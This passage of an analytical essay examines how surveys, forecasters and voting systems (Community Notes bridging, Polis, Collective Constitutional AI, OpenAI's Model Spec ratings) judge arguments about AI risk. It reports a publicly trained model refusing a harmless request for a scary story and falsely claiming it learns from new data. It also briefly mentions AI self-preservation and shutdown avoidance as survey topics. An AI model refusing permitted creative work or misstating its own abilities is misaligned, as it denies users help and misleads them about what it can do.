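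The results also have problems as evidence of persuasion. Soares co-wrote both the study and the book the talk promoted. People who had just heard a speaker argue for the risk may have felt some pressure to report a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. No second audience heard a different talk, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the quality of the arguments.

### What AI experts accept

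Experts might offer a better standard. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

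| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Experts' answers to several of the statements were correlated. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others saw it as a potential agent that people might not be able to control. The two groups' views overlapped, though. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so experts' answers depend on the wording of the conclusion too.

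Many of the experts didn't know the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew less about it were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 41% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject.

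Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't read the research. That may be true, but the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Being worried about AI could also lead people to read more about its dangers. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a safety fellowship, which selects for both interest and knowledge. At the Harvard talk, people who had heard more of the arguments didn't start out more worried than the rest.

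Field also tested how experts react to different arguments. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then said how plausible and convincing it was. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose text was a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

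Russell's text got the best reception, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and the texts barely changed people's views. Field takes this as a sign that the experts' outlooks are robust. The test was too small to support much of a conclusion, since only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. If their ratings varied about as much as their answers to the other questions, the average ratings of two texts would have had to differ by roughly 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be significantly different.

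Disagreement among experts makes it hard to use them as a standard for crowd ratings. Take the argument that capable AI agents could pursue goals that are bad for humans. An expert who thinks AI will only ever be a tool rejects its first premise, so she should score it low for cogency, while a colleague who expects AI to have its own drives could reasonably score it high. Or suppose a crowd rates the reply "we can turn it off" as moderately good, at about 2.9 out of 5. Academics' average agreement with the statement is almost the same, but safety researchers would probably think the crowd far too generous. Averaging the two groups wouldn't help, because the result would depend on how many of each the researcher had invited.

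Even if experts have no agreed ranking of whole arguments, they could still agree about parts of them. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises of optimists and pessimists into definitions, facts, causes and morals. Researchers could sort premises in a similar way, then check a crowd's judgment of the factual ones on which experts agree.

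### Forecasters who couldn't persuade each other

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, meaning people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and two AI specialists. The other 11 were specialists who were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the concerned group spent a median of 31.

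The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

Measured in percentage points, the concerned group seems to have moved 250 times as far as the sceptics. The changes in odds were similar, with the concerned group's odds falling by a quarter and the sceptics' rising by a fifth. The choice of scale matters for any poll that measures an argument by how far it moves people. If both groups met a new argument that tripled the odds of catastrophe, the concerned group would go from 20% to about 43%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.36%. In a poll that averaged changes in percentage points, the argument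 would appear to succeed with the concerned group and fail with the sceptics, although both groups had given it the same weight.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Part of the disagreement was about what makes an argument good. The concerned were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

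The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the matter. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that answering one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, which suggests that these experts' opinions are not independent.

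A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute post thinks the superforecasters' reaction is evidence about the arguments, because a long case for catastrophe that can't persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to be an exception to the usual failure of long arguments about the future. That would be a good reason to use superforecasters' ratings as an outside standard, provided skill at short-term forecasting carries over to judging arguments about long-term risks.

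The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters. On the 38 questions resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. Picking the most accurate participants would therefore not give a panel that leaned clearly to one side on that risk.

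Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%. Someone choosing judges for arguments about the speed of AI progress might reasonably prefer the specialists because of this record, but it is a weaker reason to trust them about whether fast progress would lead to catastrophe.

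## Rating systems designed to separate quality from agreement

Experts on AI disagree so much that a site can't simply replace crowd ratings with theirs. But it can change what it asks voters, how it combines their votes, or which arguments it shows them.

### Asking two questions

In 2022, LessWrong adopted separate votes on approval and agreement for comments. Only the approval vote affects a comment's place on the page and its author's karma. Karma is a running total, and users with more of it have more voting power.

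The agreement vote is meant to keep the belief effect out of the approval vote, but it may also keep out some judgments of quality. *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* describes a reader torn between voting a comment up to encourage its author and voting it down because its argument has an important flaw. With two votes, this reader could approve of the comment and disagree with it. The judgment that the argument is flawed would then go into the agreement vote, which does not affect how comments are sorted.

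On the Effective Altruism Forum, which adopted the same system later in 2022, comments' approval and agreement totals are still strongly related, with some exceptions. People may still approve of comments because they agree with them. But true comments are probably also both more useful and more widely accepted than false ones, and a comment that more people read can collect more votes of both kinds. Comparing the totals can't separate these explanations.

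The experiments on political arguments provide clearer evidence. Deans-Browne and Singmann's participants also answered two separate questions, and Edwards and Smith told theirs to judge only the reasoning, but in both cases participants' beliefs still had a large effect on their ratings. A separate agreement button therefore probably won't stop voters' opinions from affecting how they judge quality.

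It does give the site the information it needs to correct for those opinions. Suppose 100 people vote on two opposing arguments:

| | Voters who agree | Approval among them | Voters who disagree | Approval among them | Overall approval | Equal weight for each camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the majority side | 70 | 80% | 30 | 40% | 68% | 60% |
| Argument for the minority side | 30 | 90% | 70 | 50% | 62% | 70% |

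The first argument has more approval overall, but the second does better among both its supporters and its opponents. A site that kept each person's pair of votes could publish the last column. LessWrong's displayed totals aren't enough to calculate it, because they don't show which of the people who approved also disagreed.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Bridging scores target the same distortion without asking voters for their opinions. The largest system of this kind is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context to it, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits them with a formula:

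predicted rating = general mean + rater's leniency + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean is the same for every rating. Leniency is a rater's tendency to mark notes as helpful regardless of what they say. The viewpoint term is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note's own score is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X generally publishes a note only if this score reaches 0.4.

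X infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings instead of asking about their politics. It estimates all the viewpoints and scores together, searching for the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. People who rate the same notes in the same way end up with similar estimated viewpoints. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the penalty is five times as heavy on leniency and the note's own score as on the viewpoints. When a few ratings could mean either that a note is good or that its raters share its politics, the fit therefore favours the political explanation.

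Suppose the general mean is 0.2 and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. There are 70 raters in camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and 30 in camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. Everyone in camp A rates the first note helpful and everyone in camp B rates it unhelpful. The second note gets an average of 0.65 from both camps. Leaving out the penalty, the scores are:

| | Average in camp A | Average in camp B | Average of all 100 | Note's viewpoint | Note's own score | Published? |
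|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | +0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| Second note | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 in camp A and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 in camp B, which matches the ratings. This note has the higher plain average, but much of its approval comes from sharing a viewpoint with the larger camp. In this example, a note's own score is the midpoint of the two camps' averages minus the general mean, so it gives the two camps equal weight.

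Leniency matters because some people mark almost everything as helpful. If Ann's leniency is +0.4, the formula predicts a rating of 0.6 from her for a neutral note with a score of zero. A "helpful" rating from her is 0.4 above that prediction, while the same rating from someone with zero leniency is 0.8 above the prediction for that person.

The formula closely resembles the one Kornilova and colleagues fitted to debate.org votes, with the note's own score in place of general appeal. It has the same limitation, because any style or mistake that appeals to both camps also raises the score.

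### What happened when X changed the rule

Until 28 February 2022, a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful, so a group that made up 84% of the raters could publish a note that everyone else rejected. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after X replaced this rule with bridging.

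After the change, raters' estimated viewpoints fell less clearly into two groups, including among contributors active in both periods. A measure of how neatly contributors split into opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so people disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed group lines less closely.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Ten outside evaluators rated the helpfulness of 80 randomly chosen notes from each period. The later notes averaged 28.8 and the earlier ones 15.5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155). X changed the rule for everyone at once, so even a clear improvement might have come from new contributors or a different mix of topics. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish what caused the changes.

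Other researchers have checked notes for accuracy, which is closer to an outside standard but is only part of argument quality. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, cites emerging research finding that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some subjects.

Bridging also leaves most notes unpublished. Only about 13% of posts with at least one note have a published one, and it appears on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the reposting is over. This delay would matter less in a public consultation that stayed open for weeks, but the shortage of ratings would still be a problem. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm left only 1.3% of helpful notes unpublished when every rater rated every note. With a larger set of notes and raters, it left over 40% of helpful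 notes unpublished, and over 80% when raters varied a lot in leniency.

### What raters learn to do

Contributors still vote along partisan lines under bridging. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, reports that contributors tend to rate notes by people of the opposite affiliation as unhelpful. It also describes results in which a small fraction of low-quality raters kept helpful notes from being published.

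Another problem is that X's method for deciding which raters to trust rewards them for guessing the final verdict on a note. In September 2022, X began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched that verdict, and new contributors now need a high enough score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

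That fall could mean that people had become fairer, much as Bertani and colleagues suggest for the earlier change, but Alimohammadi and colleagues think that many raters in the minority were conforming. It is hard to tell which from ratings alone, because a rater who has come to appreciate the other side's notes and one who is trying to earn writing privileges would both press "helpful". If Alimohammadi and colleagues are right, some of the agreement between camps comes from raters herding towards the result they expect, even though nobody copied a displayed vote.

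Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent they are instead of how often they agree with the verdict. Their method predicts each rating from the note, the rater's leniency and the rater's viewpoint, then gives more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to the predictions. If Ann's ratings typically miss the prediction by 0.1 and Ben's by 0.2, Ann gets four times Ben's weight, even if she usually disagrees with the majority. The method predicted unseen ratings better than X's algorithm did. But someone who always votes for her own side is also very consistent, so the method gives predictable raters more weight whether or not they are good judges.

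Raters may also judge notes about difficult questions more harshly. In *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), raters marked down the top note for missing key points more often when the claim seemed harder to check, but they were no more likely to call the note incorrect. A reply to a technical argument about auditing a model would probably face the same complaint, because a few sentences can rarely cover everything.

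### Sound arguments that only one camp accepts

The main objection to bridging is that a sound argument may never appear if one camp rejects it. In the worked example, a note that everyone in one camp approves and everyone in the other rejects scores only 0.3. To reach 0.4, it needs an average rating of at least 0.2 from the opposing camp. Opponents of a ban on an AI system can therefore keep even good arguments for the ban from appearing by rating all such arguments at zero.

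This objection is mostly about the cutoff. In the additive model from the theory section, a good argument gets a higher bridging score than a bad one on the same side, so a site that ranked arguments by this score without hiding any would still put the good one first. But this works only if opponents rate the good argument at least slightly higher. If they reject all of the other side's arguments equally, their votes don't show which ones are better.

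A bridging score can also favour statements that are popular in both camps because they avoid the dispute. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a website for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. The only posts that both groups like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, so bridging fills the page with posts about him. In a debate about AI, the equivalent might be a comment that AI should benefit everyone, which gives nobody a reason to choose one policy over another.

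The results also depend on which divisions the system can detect. Community Notes places each person on a single viewpoint scale, which mostly separates left from right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding it reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third division barely helped.

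Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and that left and right raters hardly disagreed about. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second division, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note can therefore go unpublished because it divides people in another way, even if left and right agree on it. Adding a second viewpoint to the formula wouldn't be enough to get these notes published, because their own scores were low in both versions of the model. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them, and some may just be less helpful.

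X published 21.7% of notes on AI and technology, but only 7.4% on elections and 6.7% on immigration. This suggests that AI is still less partisan than those subjects. However, Andreou and Sirivianos sorted the notes by keyword, and a note about a fake image is very different from an argument about regulation. People who argue about AI may be divided more by whether they trust AI companies or expect rapid progress than by left and right. A bridging system that grouped them by left and right could count agreement within one of these camps as agreement between opponents.

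### Random order, hidden votes and position correction

Two-question voting and bridging do not reduce the order effect, and raters who can see earlier votes can still copy them. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that a site could show new items with few votes in random order, or hide their vote counts until enough people have voted.

Random order gives every argument the same chance of being seen. Suppose a site shows two new arguments to 100 randomly chosen readers each, without vote counts, and all of them vote. If 60% of readers would approve of one and 50% of the other, the better-liked argument comes out ahead about 92% of the time. But this method requires a lot of reading. In a consultation with 628 proposals, the median in the survey by Janssens and Van De Putte, 6,280 people would each have to read ten proposals for every proposal to get 100 readings. They would also read many weak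 proposals that they could have skipped with a ranking.

Hiding vote counts stops readers from directly copying earlier votes, but it achieves less if the site still sorts by votes, because readers can tell that the top comment is popular. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, points out that the experiment didn't sort comments by popularity and infers that herding would be worse on sites that do, such as LessWrong. Hiding counts also makes it harder for people to decide what to read and for regular users to counteract a few unfair early downvotes.

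The other approach is to leave the ranking in place and correct the votes afterwards. Burghardt and colleagues' algorithm records which answer was on top when each person voted, then uses their model to estimate how many people would prefer each answer if position didn't matter. In the earlier example, 20% of voters automatically chose the top argument, and the line about being a number in a machine won by 52 votes to 48 when it was on top. Without its 20 automatic votes, it has 32 of the remaining 80, or 40%. The algorithm therefore moves the appeals argument to the top, even though it has fewer votes.

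In simulations of up to 20,000 votes, this method put the better answer first at least as often as ranking by popularity did, and its advantage grew with the number of votes. It needs an estimate of how many people automatically choose the top answer. If nobody did that in the example, the 52 votes would reflect a real preference for the machine line, and a site that assumed 20% would wrongly demote it, at least until it had votes with the lines shown in both orders. Burghardt and colleagues found that even when the method's assumptions were wrong, it usually did about as well as popularity ranking or better. But they tested it only in simulations with two options, and a list of 60 arguments would need a more complicated model.

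*Beyond Exchangeability* (2016) tested an earlier method on real online communities. It separated each response's estimated quality from its position in the display, then compared both with how positive the comments on the response were. The quality estimates matched the tone of the comments more closely than position did, with less than half the average error. The comments are a useful check because they aren't votes, but they come from the same community, so a response that flatters its members could get both high votes and positive comments.

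Like Stoddard's estimates of quality, the corrected votes in a debate about AI would still include the belief effect.

### Making room for every sizeable group

Even with an accurate score for each argument, one group can take all the top places, as in Janssens and Van De Putte's example. Revel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, address this with a condition called justified representation. It applies to a site with n users and room for k comments. In every group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment, at least one member must approve of one of the chosen comments.

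Their example has three red users, three blue users and room for three comments, so two users are enough to form a group. A bridging score picks the three comments with the most approval across the colours. One red user and one blue user approve of all three, and the other four users approve of none. The other two red users both approve of another comment, and the other two blue users both approve of a different one. For each of these pairs, the condition therefore requires the site to include a comment that at least one of the two approves of.

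Revel and colleagues tested this on comments about campus protests from two online sessions with about 300 participants each. They chose eight comments on each of ten questions, so a group needed about 38 people to qualify. They first used three ordinary scores: total approvals, approval from the political group that liked the comment least, and a computer program's rating of how respectful and well reasoned the text was. They then added the representation condition.

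| Score used to choose comments | Users with no comment they approve of, before | After | How much higher the total score was without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 18% | 5% | 5% |
| Approval in the least favourable political group | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| Program's rating of the text | 4% | 2% | 18% |

Representing every qualifying group lowered the bridging score only slightly, because this took at most two comments and left at least six places for the highest scorers. In theory, a site choosing ten comments might have to accept only a tenth of the best possible bridging score, but that can't happen when opinion falls into a few groups that each have a comment all their members like.

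Participants didn't vote on every comment, so many of the approvals are predictions of how they would have voted. Revel and colleagues only re-ranked old comments, so the results don't show whether readers would learn more or argue better with the new lists.

Under the condition, a group of 100 people counts as represented if one member approves of one comment, even if that comment isn't the group's best. If the minority camp approves of both a careful argument and a slogan, a site could satisfy the condition by showing only the slogan. Representative ranking addresses the problem of sound arguments that only one camp accepts by giving that camp some space, but it leaves open how to choose the argument that fills it.

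### Choosing arguments by published rules

*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) proposes that a public rule should choose which arguments each voter sees before a binding vote. Anyone who wanted to know why a voter saw some arguments and not others could repeat the calculation from public records and challenge the result. The rule would use only people's endorsements and the links that mark one argument as rebutting or reinforcing another, without considering who wrote an argument or interpreting its text. Each voter could change how much weight the links carry.

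In about 17,000 simulated tests of the rule, artificial voters submitted and endorsed arguments. One measure was the share of all reasons raised so far that appeared in the arguments a voter saw. On this measure, the rule came within about 3.5 percentage points of the maximum any method could have achieved, so a secret algorithm could have done only slightly better.

But when every submission contained a real reason, a random selection covered the reasons about as well as the rule. The rule did put varied reasons nearer the top and choose arguments with 3.3 times as many endorsements. It also covered more reasons than the random selection once some submissions contained no reason, and its lead grew as such submissions became more common.

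Suppose someone files an entry under "appeals" that reads only "Appeals are what this is all about!" The label is correct, but the entry gives no reason for telling applicants about the software. A rule that doesn't use the text can't detect this, and can rank the entry low only if voters have endorsed it less than the full argument about appeals. Syed and colleagues attribute the rule's advantage to the links, which they say amplify the distinctions voters already make. If voters endorse the slogan because they agree with it, the links could amplify the effect of that agreement too.

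People can also manipulate a public rule. When a coalition in the simulations flooded the ballot with arguments that all made the same point, the share of reasons that voters saw fell from 81% to 34%. Adjusting for the number of authors raised it only to 44%. The simulations don't show how real people would endorse arguments or react to seeing the rule.

### Why none of these systems measures quality directly

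Each system corrects a particular error, and most of the evidence concerns that error rather than the quality of the top-rated arguments.

| System | Distortion it targets | Best evidence | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-question voting | Belief effect | Forum totals still move together; in experiments, separate questions did not remove the effect | Opinions still influence the vote on quality |
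| Bridging score | Belief effect when one camp is larger | Less division after X adopted it; no statistically significant gain in outside ratings of notes | Errors both camps share; sound arguments that one camp rejects |
| Random order and hidden votes | Order effect and herding | Experiments show that position and displayed votes change choices | Belief effect; more weak arguments to read |
| Position-corrected ranking | Order effect and herding | Simulations with two options; a closer fit to the tone of comments | Belief effect; depends on a model of how people vote |
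| Representative ranking | One group taking all the top places | Fewer people unrepresented when researchers re-ranked old comments | Whether each group's best argument appears |
| Published selection rules | Hidden or unaccountable choice of arguments | Simulations only | Depends on voters to recognise a missing reason |

A site could combine several of these methods by showing new arguments in random order with hidden votes, calculating a bridging score from the results, and reserving some places for groups that would otherwise have none. The result would probably be fairer than a plain count of upvotes, because the methods correct different errors. But it would still measure the crowd's approval, which reflects argument quality only as far as voters can recognise it.

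The music control, which came third for how compelling it was in the AI Impacts polls, is an example of a flawed argument that these systems could miss. If people rated it highly because it is plausible as a claim about music, worried and unworried people may well have given it similar ratings. It would then get a good bridging score, and random order would not lower it. In this case, it would be more useful to ask a narrower question, such as whether the claim would make the conclusion more likely if it were true. Researchers could test each system by planting flawed arguments like this one and checking whether their ranks fall.

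## Public ratings as input to AI values and AI policy

Some developers and governments use public votes to set rules, not just to rank what the public says. People in these projects mostly rate proposed rules, a chatbot's answers or one another's values rather than arguments, so a rule can win wide support before anyone has examined a reason for it.

### How votes became a constitution

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of written principles. During training, a model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Later training rewards answers like the ones it picked. Anthropic compiled the original list itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, let members of the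 public supply the principles.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote agree, disagree or pass on rules such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The researchers wrote the first 21 rules, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

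The researchers removed about three quarters of the statements because they were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. The average participant had voted on at most about an eighth of the 275 that remained. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a chatbot couldn't report anything. That reason would be weaker for today's AI agents, many of which can send emails.

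Polis sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. Here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the rules by group-aware consensus, a relative of the bridging scores in the previous section. It multiplies together the levels of agreement in each group:

group-aware consensus = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

Pᵢ = (agree votes in group i + 1) / (all votes in group i + 2)

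This formula comes from *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper co-written by the creators of the Polis platform. The added 1 and 2 give every rule a score of one half before anyone votes and make little difference once many people have voted. Passes count toward the vote total, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

Huang and colleagues took rules from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The table shows how three invented rules would have done if one group were twice the size of the other.

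| Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus | Above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 90% | 0.70 | No |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.72 | No, narrowly |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

The rule with the least overall support is the only one to get in, because neither group objects to it much.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for Polis to put them in their own group. Suppose one participant in ten has a disability, and the participants with disabilities all reject a rule that everyone else accepts. If they are spread evenly across the two groups, the rule scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and enters the constitution.

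The formula also kept some of the hardest questions out of the constitution. One statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement across the groups, so the constitution doesn't rank these priorities.

The researchers then merged overlapping rules by hand and rewrote each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution gave its 75 principles equal weight, whether they had scored 0.96 or 0.73, and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

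### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities.

The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Raters slightly preferred the other model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

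The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles on impartiality. If so, the result isn't a failure, because people may not want a chatbot to share their politics, and these participants had voted for one that stayed neutral.

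Other answers show how a popular rule can produce bad results when a model applies it. One principle was "Choose the response that is least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. The people who voted for that rule may well have been thinking of a menacing AI rather than ghost stories, but we can't tell from the votes.

Another principle favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said that it got smarter the more data it saw. The other model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. Participants had voted for a quality they wanted an AI to have, and training seems to have taught the model to claim to have it.

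Huang and colleagues chose these prompts to bring out differences, so such answers may be rare in ordinary use. They also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

### What the voting software decides

Polis chooses which statement to show each person next. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined the software and the records of 119 Polis conversations. The chance of showing a statement is proportional to:

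[agree share × (1 − pass share) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−votes/5))]²

Extremity measures how strongly a statement separates the groups, and the last term gives a temporary boost to new statements. Because the formula includes the agree share but not the disagree share, it gives higher priority to statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of an equally extreme one that everyone disagreed with, and after 30 votes it gets 961 times the priority.

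This can produce something like herding even though nobody sees how others voted. Suppose 90% of each of two groups would agree with a rule, but the first few voters happen to dislike it, so Polis rarely shows it afterwards. With only five votes from each group, the rule's expected group-aware consensus is about 0.62, below Anthropic's cut-off. With 70 votes from each, it would be about 0.79. Polis intended to use this priority formula from 2018, but a bug gave all statements equal priority between March 2025 and July 2026. Gelauff suggests using that period as a natural experiment to test how much the formula matters.

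The number of opinion groups also depends on the software, which always looks for between two and five. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous groups. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, and it usually rose.

Changing the number of groups can change how the rules rank, even if nobody changes a vote. Suppose rule X has 95% support in one group and 80% in another, while rule Y has 87% in both. X scores 0.760 (0.95 × 0.80) and Y scores 0.757 (0.87 × 0.87). If the software splits the second group into equal halves, with 100% support for X in one and 60% in the other, X falls to 0.57. Y, with 87% support in all three groups, falls only to 0.66 and now ranks above X.

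Since nobody votes on every statement, the software also has to fill in missing votes. When Polis draws its map of opinion, it replaces each missing vote with the average of the votes others cast on that statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes inferring unseen votes as a common solution on such platforms. The resulting groups are based partly on estimates of how people would have voted.

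The wording of statements can also affect the results. The best-known use of Polis in policy came in 2015, when Taiwan's vTaiwan process used it to ask the public how to regulate Uber. The nearly 2,000 participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, though both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance. According to Small and colleagues, opponents of Uber tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. A summary of public opinion on taxis could therefore differ depending on which of these statements someone had submitted.

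### OpenAI's ratings of answers

People may find it easier to judge a chatbot's answer than an abstract rule. OpenAI asked people to judge answers as input to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

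OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

That 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems, because the model that applied the Spec had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model read the text, so some of the agreement may come from the model's knowledge of what people like.

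The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by staff and some by a reasoning model. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed that the proposals expressed what they meant.

A follow-up used the same participants' views on what makes an answer good. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, had people rate six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and let them add criteria of their own. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

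points = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

A criterion that 16 people rate at +8 is worth 8 × 2 = 16 points. Only the person who adds a criterion rates it, so an added criterion rated +10 is worth 10 points. One enthusiastic person can therefore count for more than half as much as 16 people who broadly agree. A shorter version of the data keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the biases of the dominant views in their sample.

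To check the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. As the earlier sections suggest, the scores predicted crowd preferences better than individual ones. The criteria therefore predict what people like, but they don't show that those preferences are right.

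But many of the criteria require good reasoning. For the question of whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the shorter list includes evidence from real trials, thorough arguments on both sides and a discussion of the effect on work. The participants didn't have to know the answer to say how a model should deal with the question.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI presented the Spec as a framework that people outside the company can help shape and wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment.

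### Shared statements and wiser values

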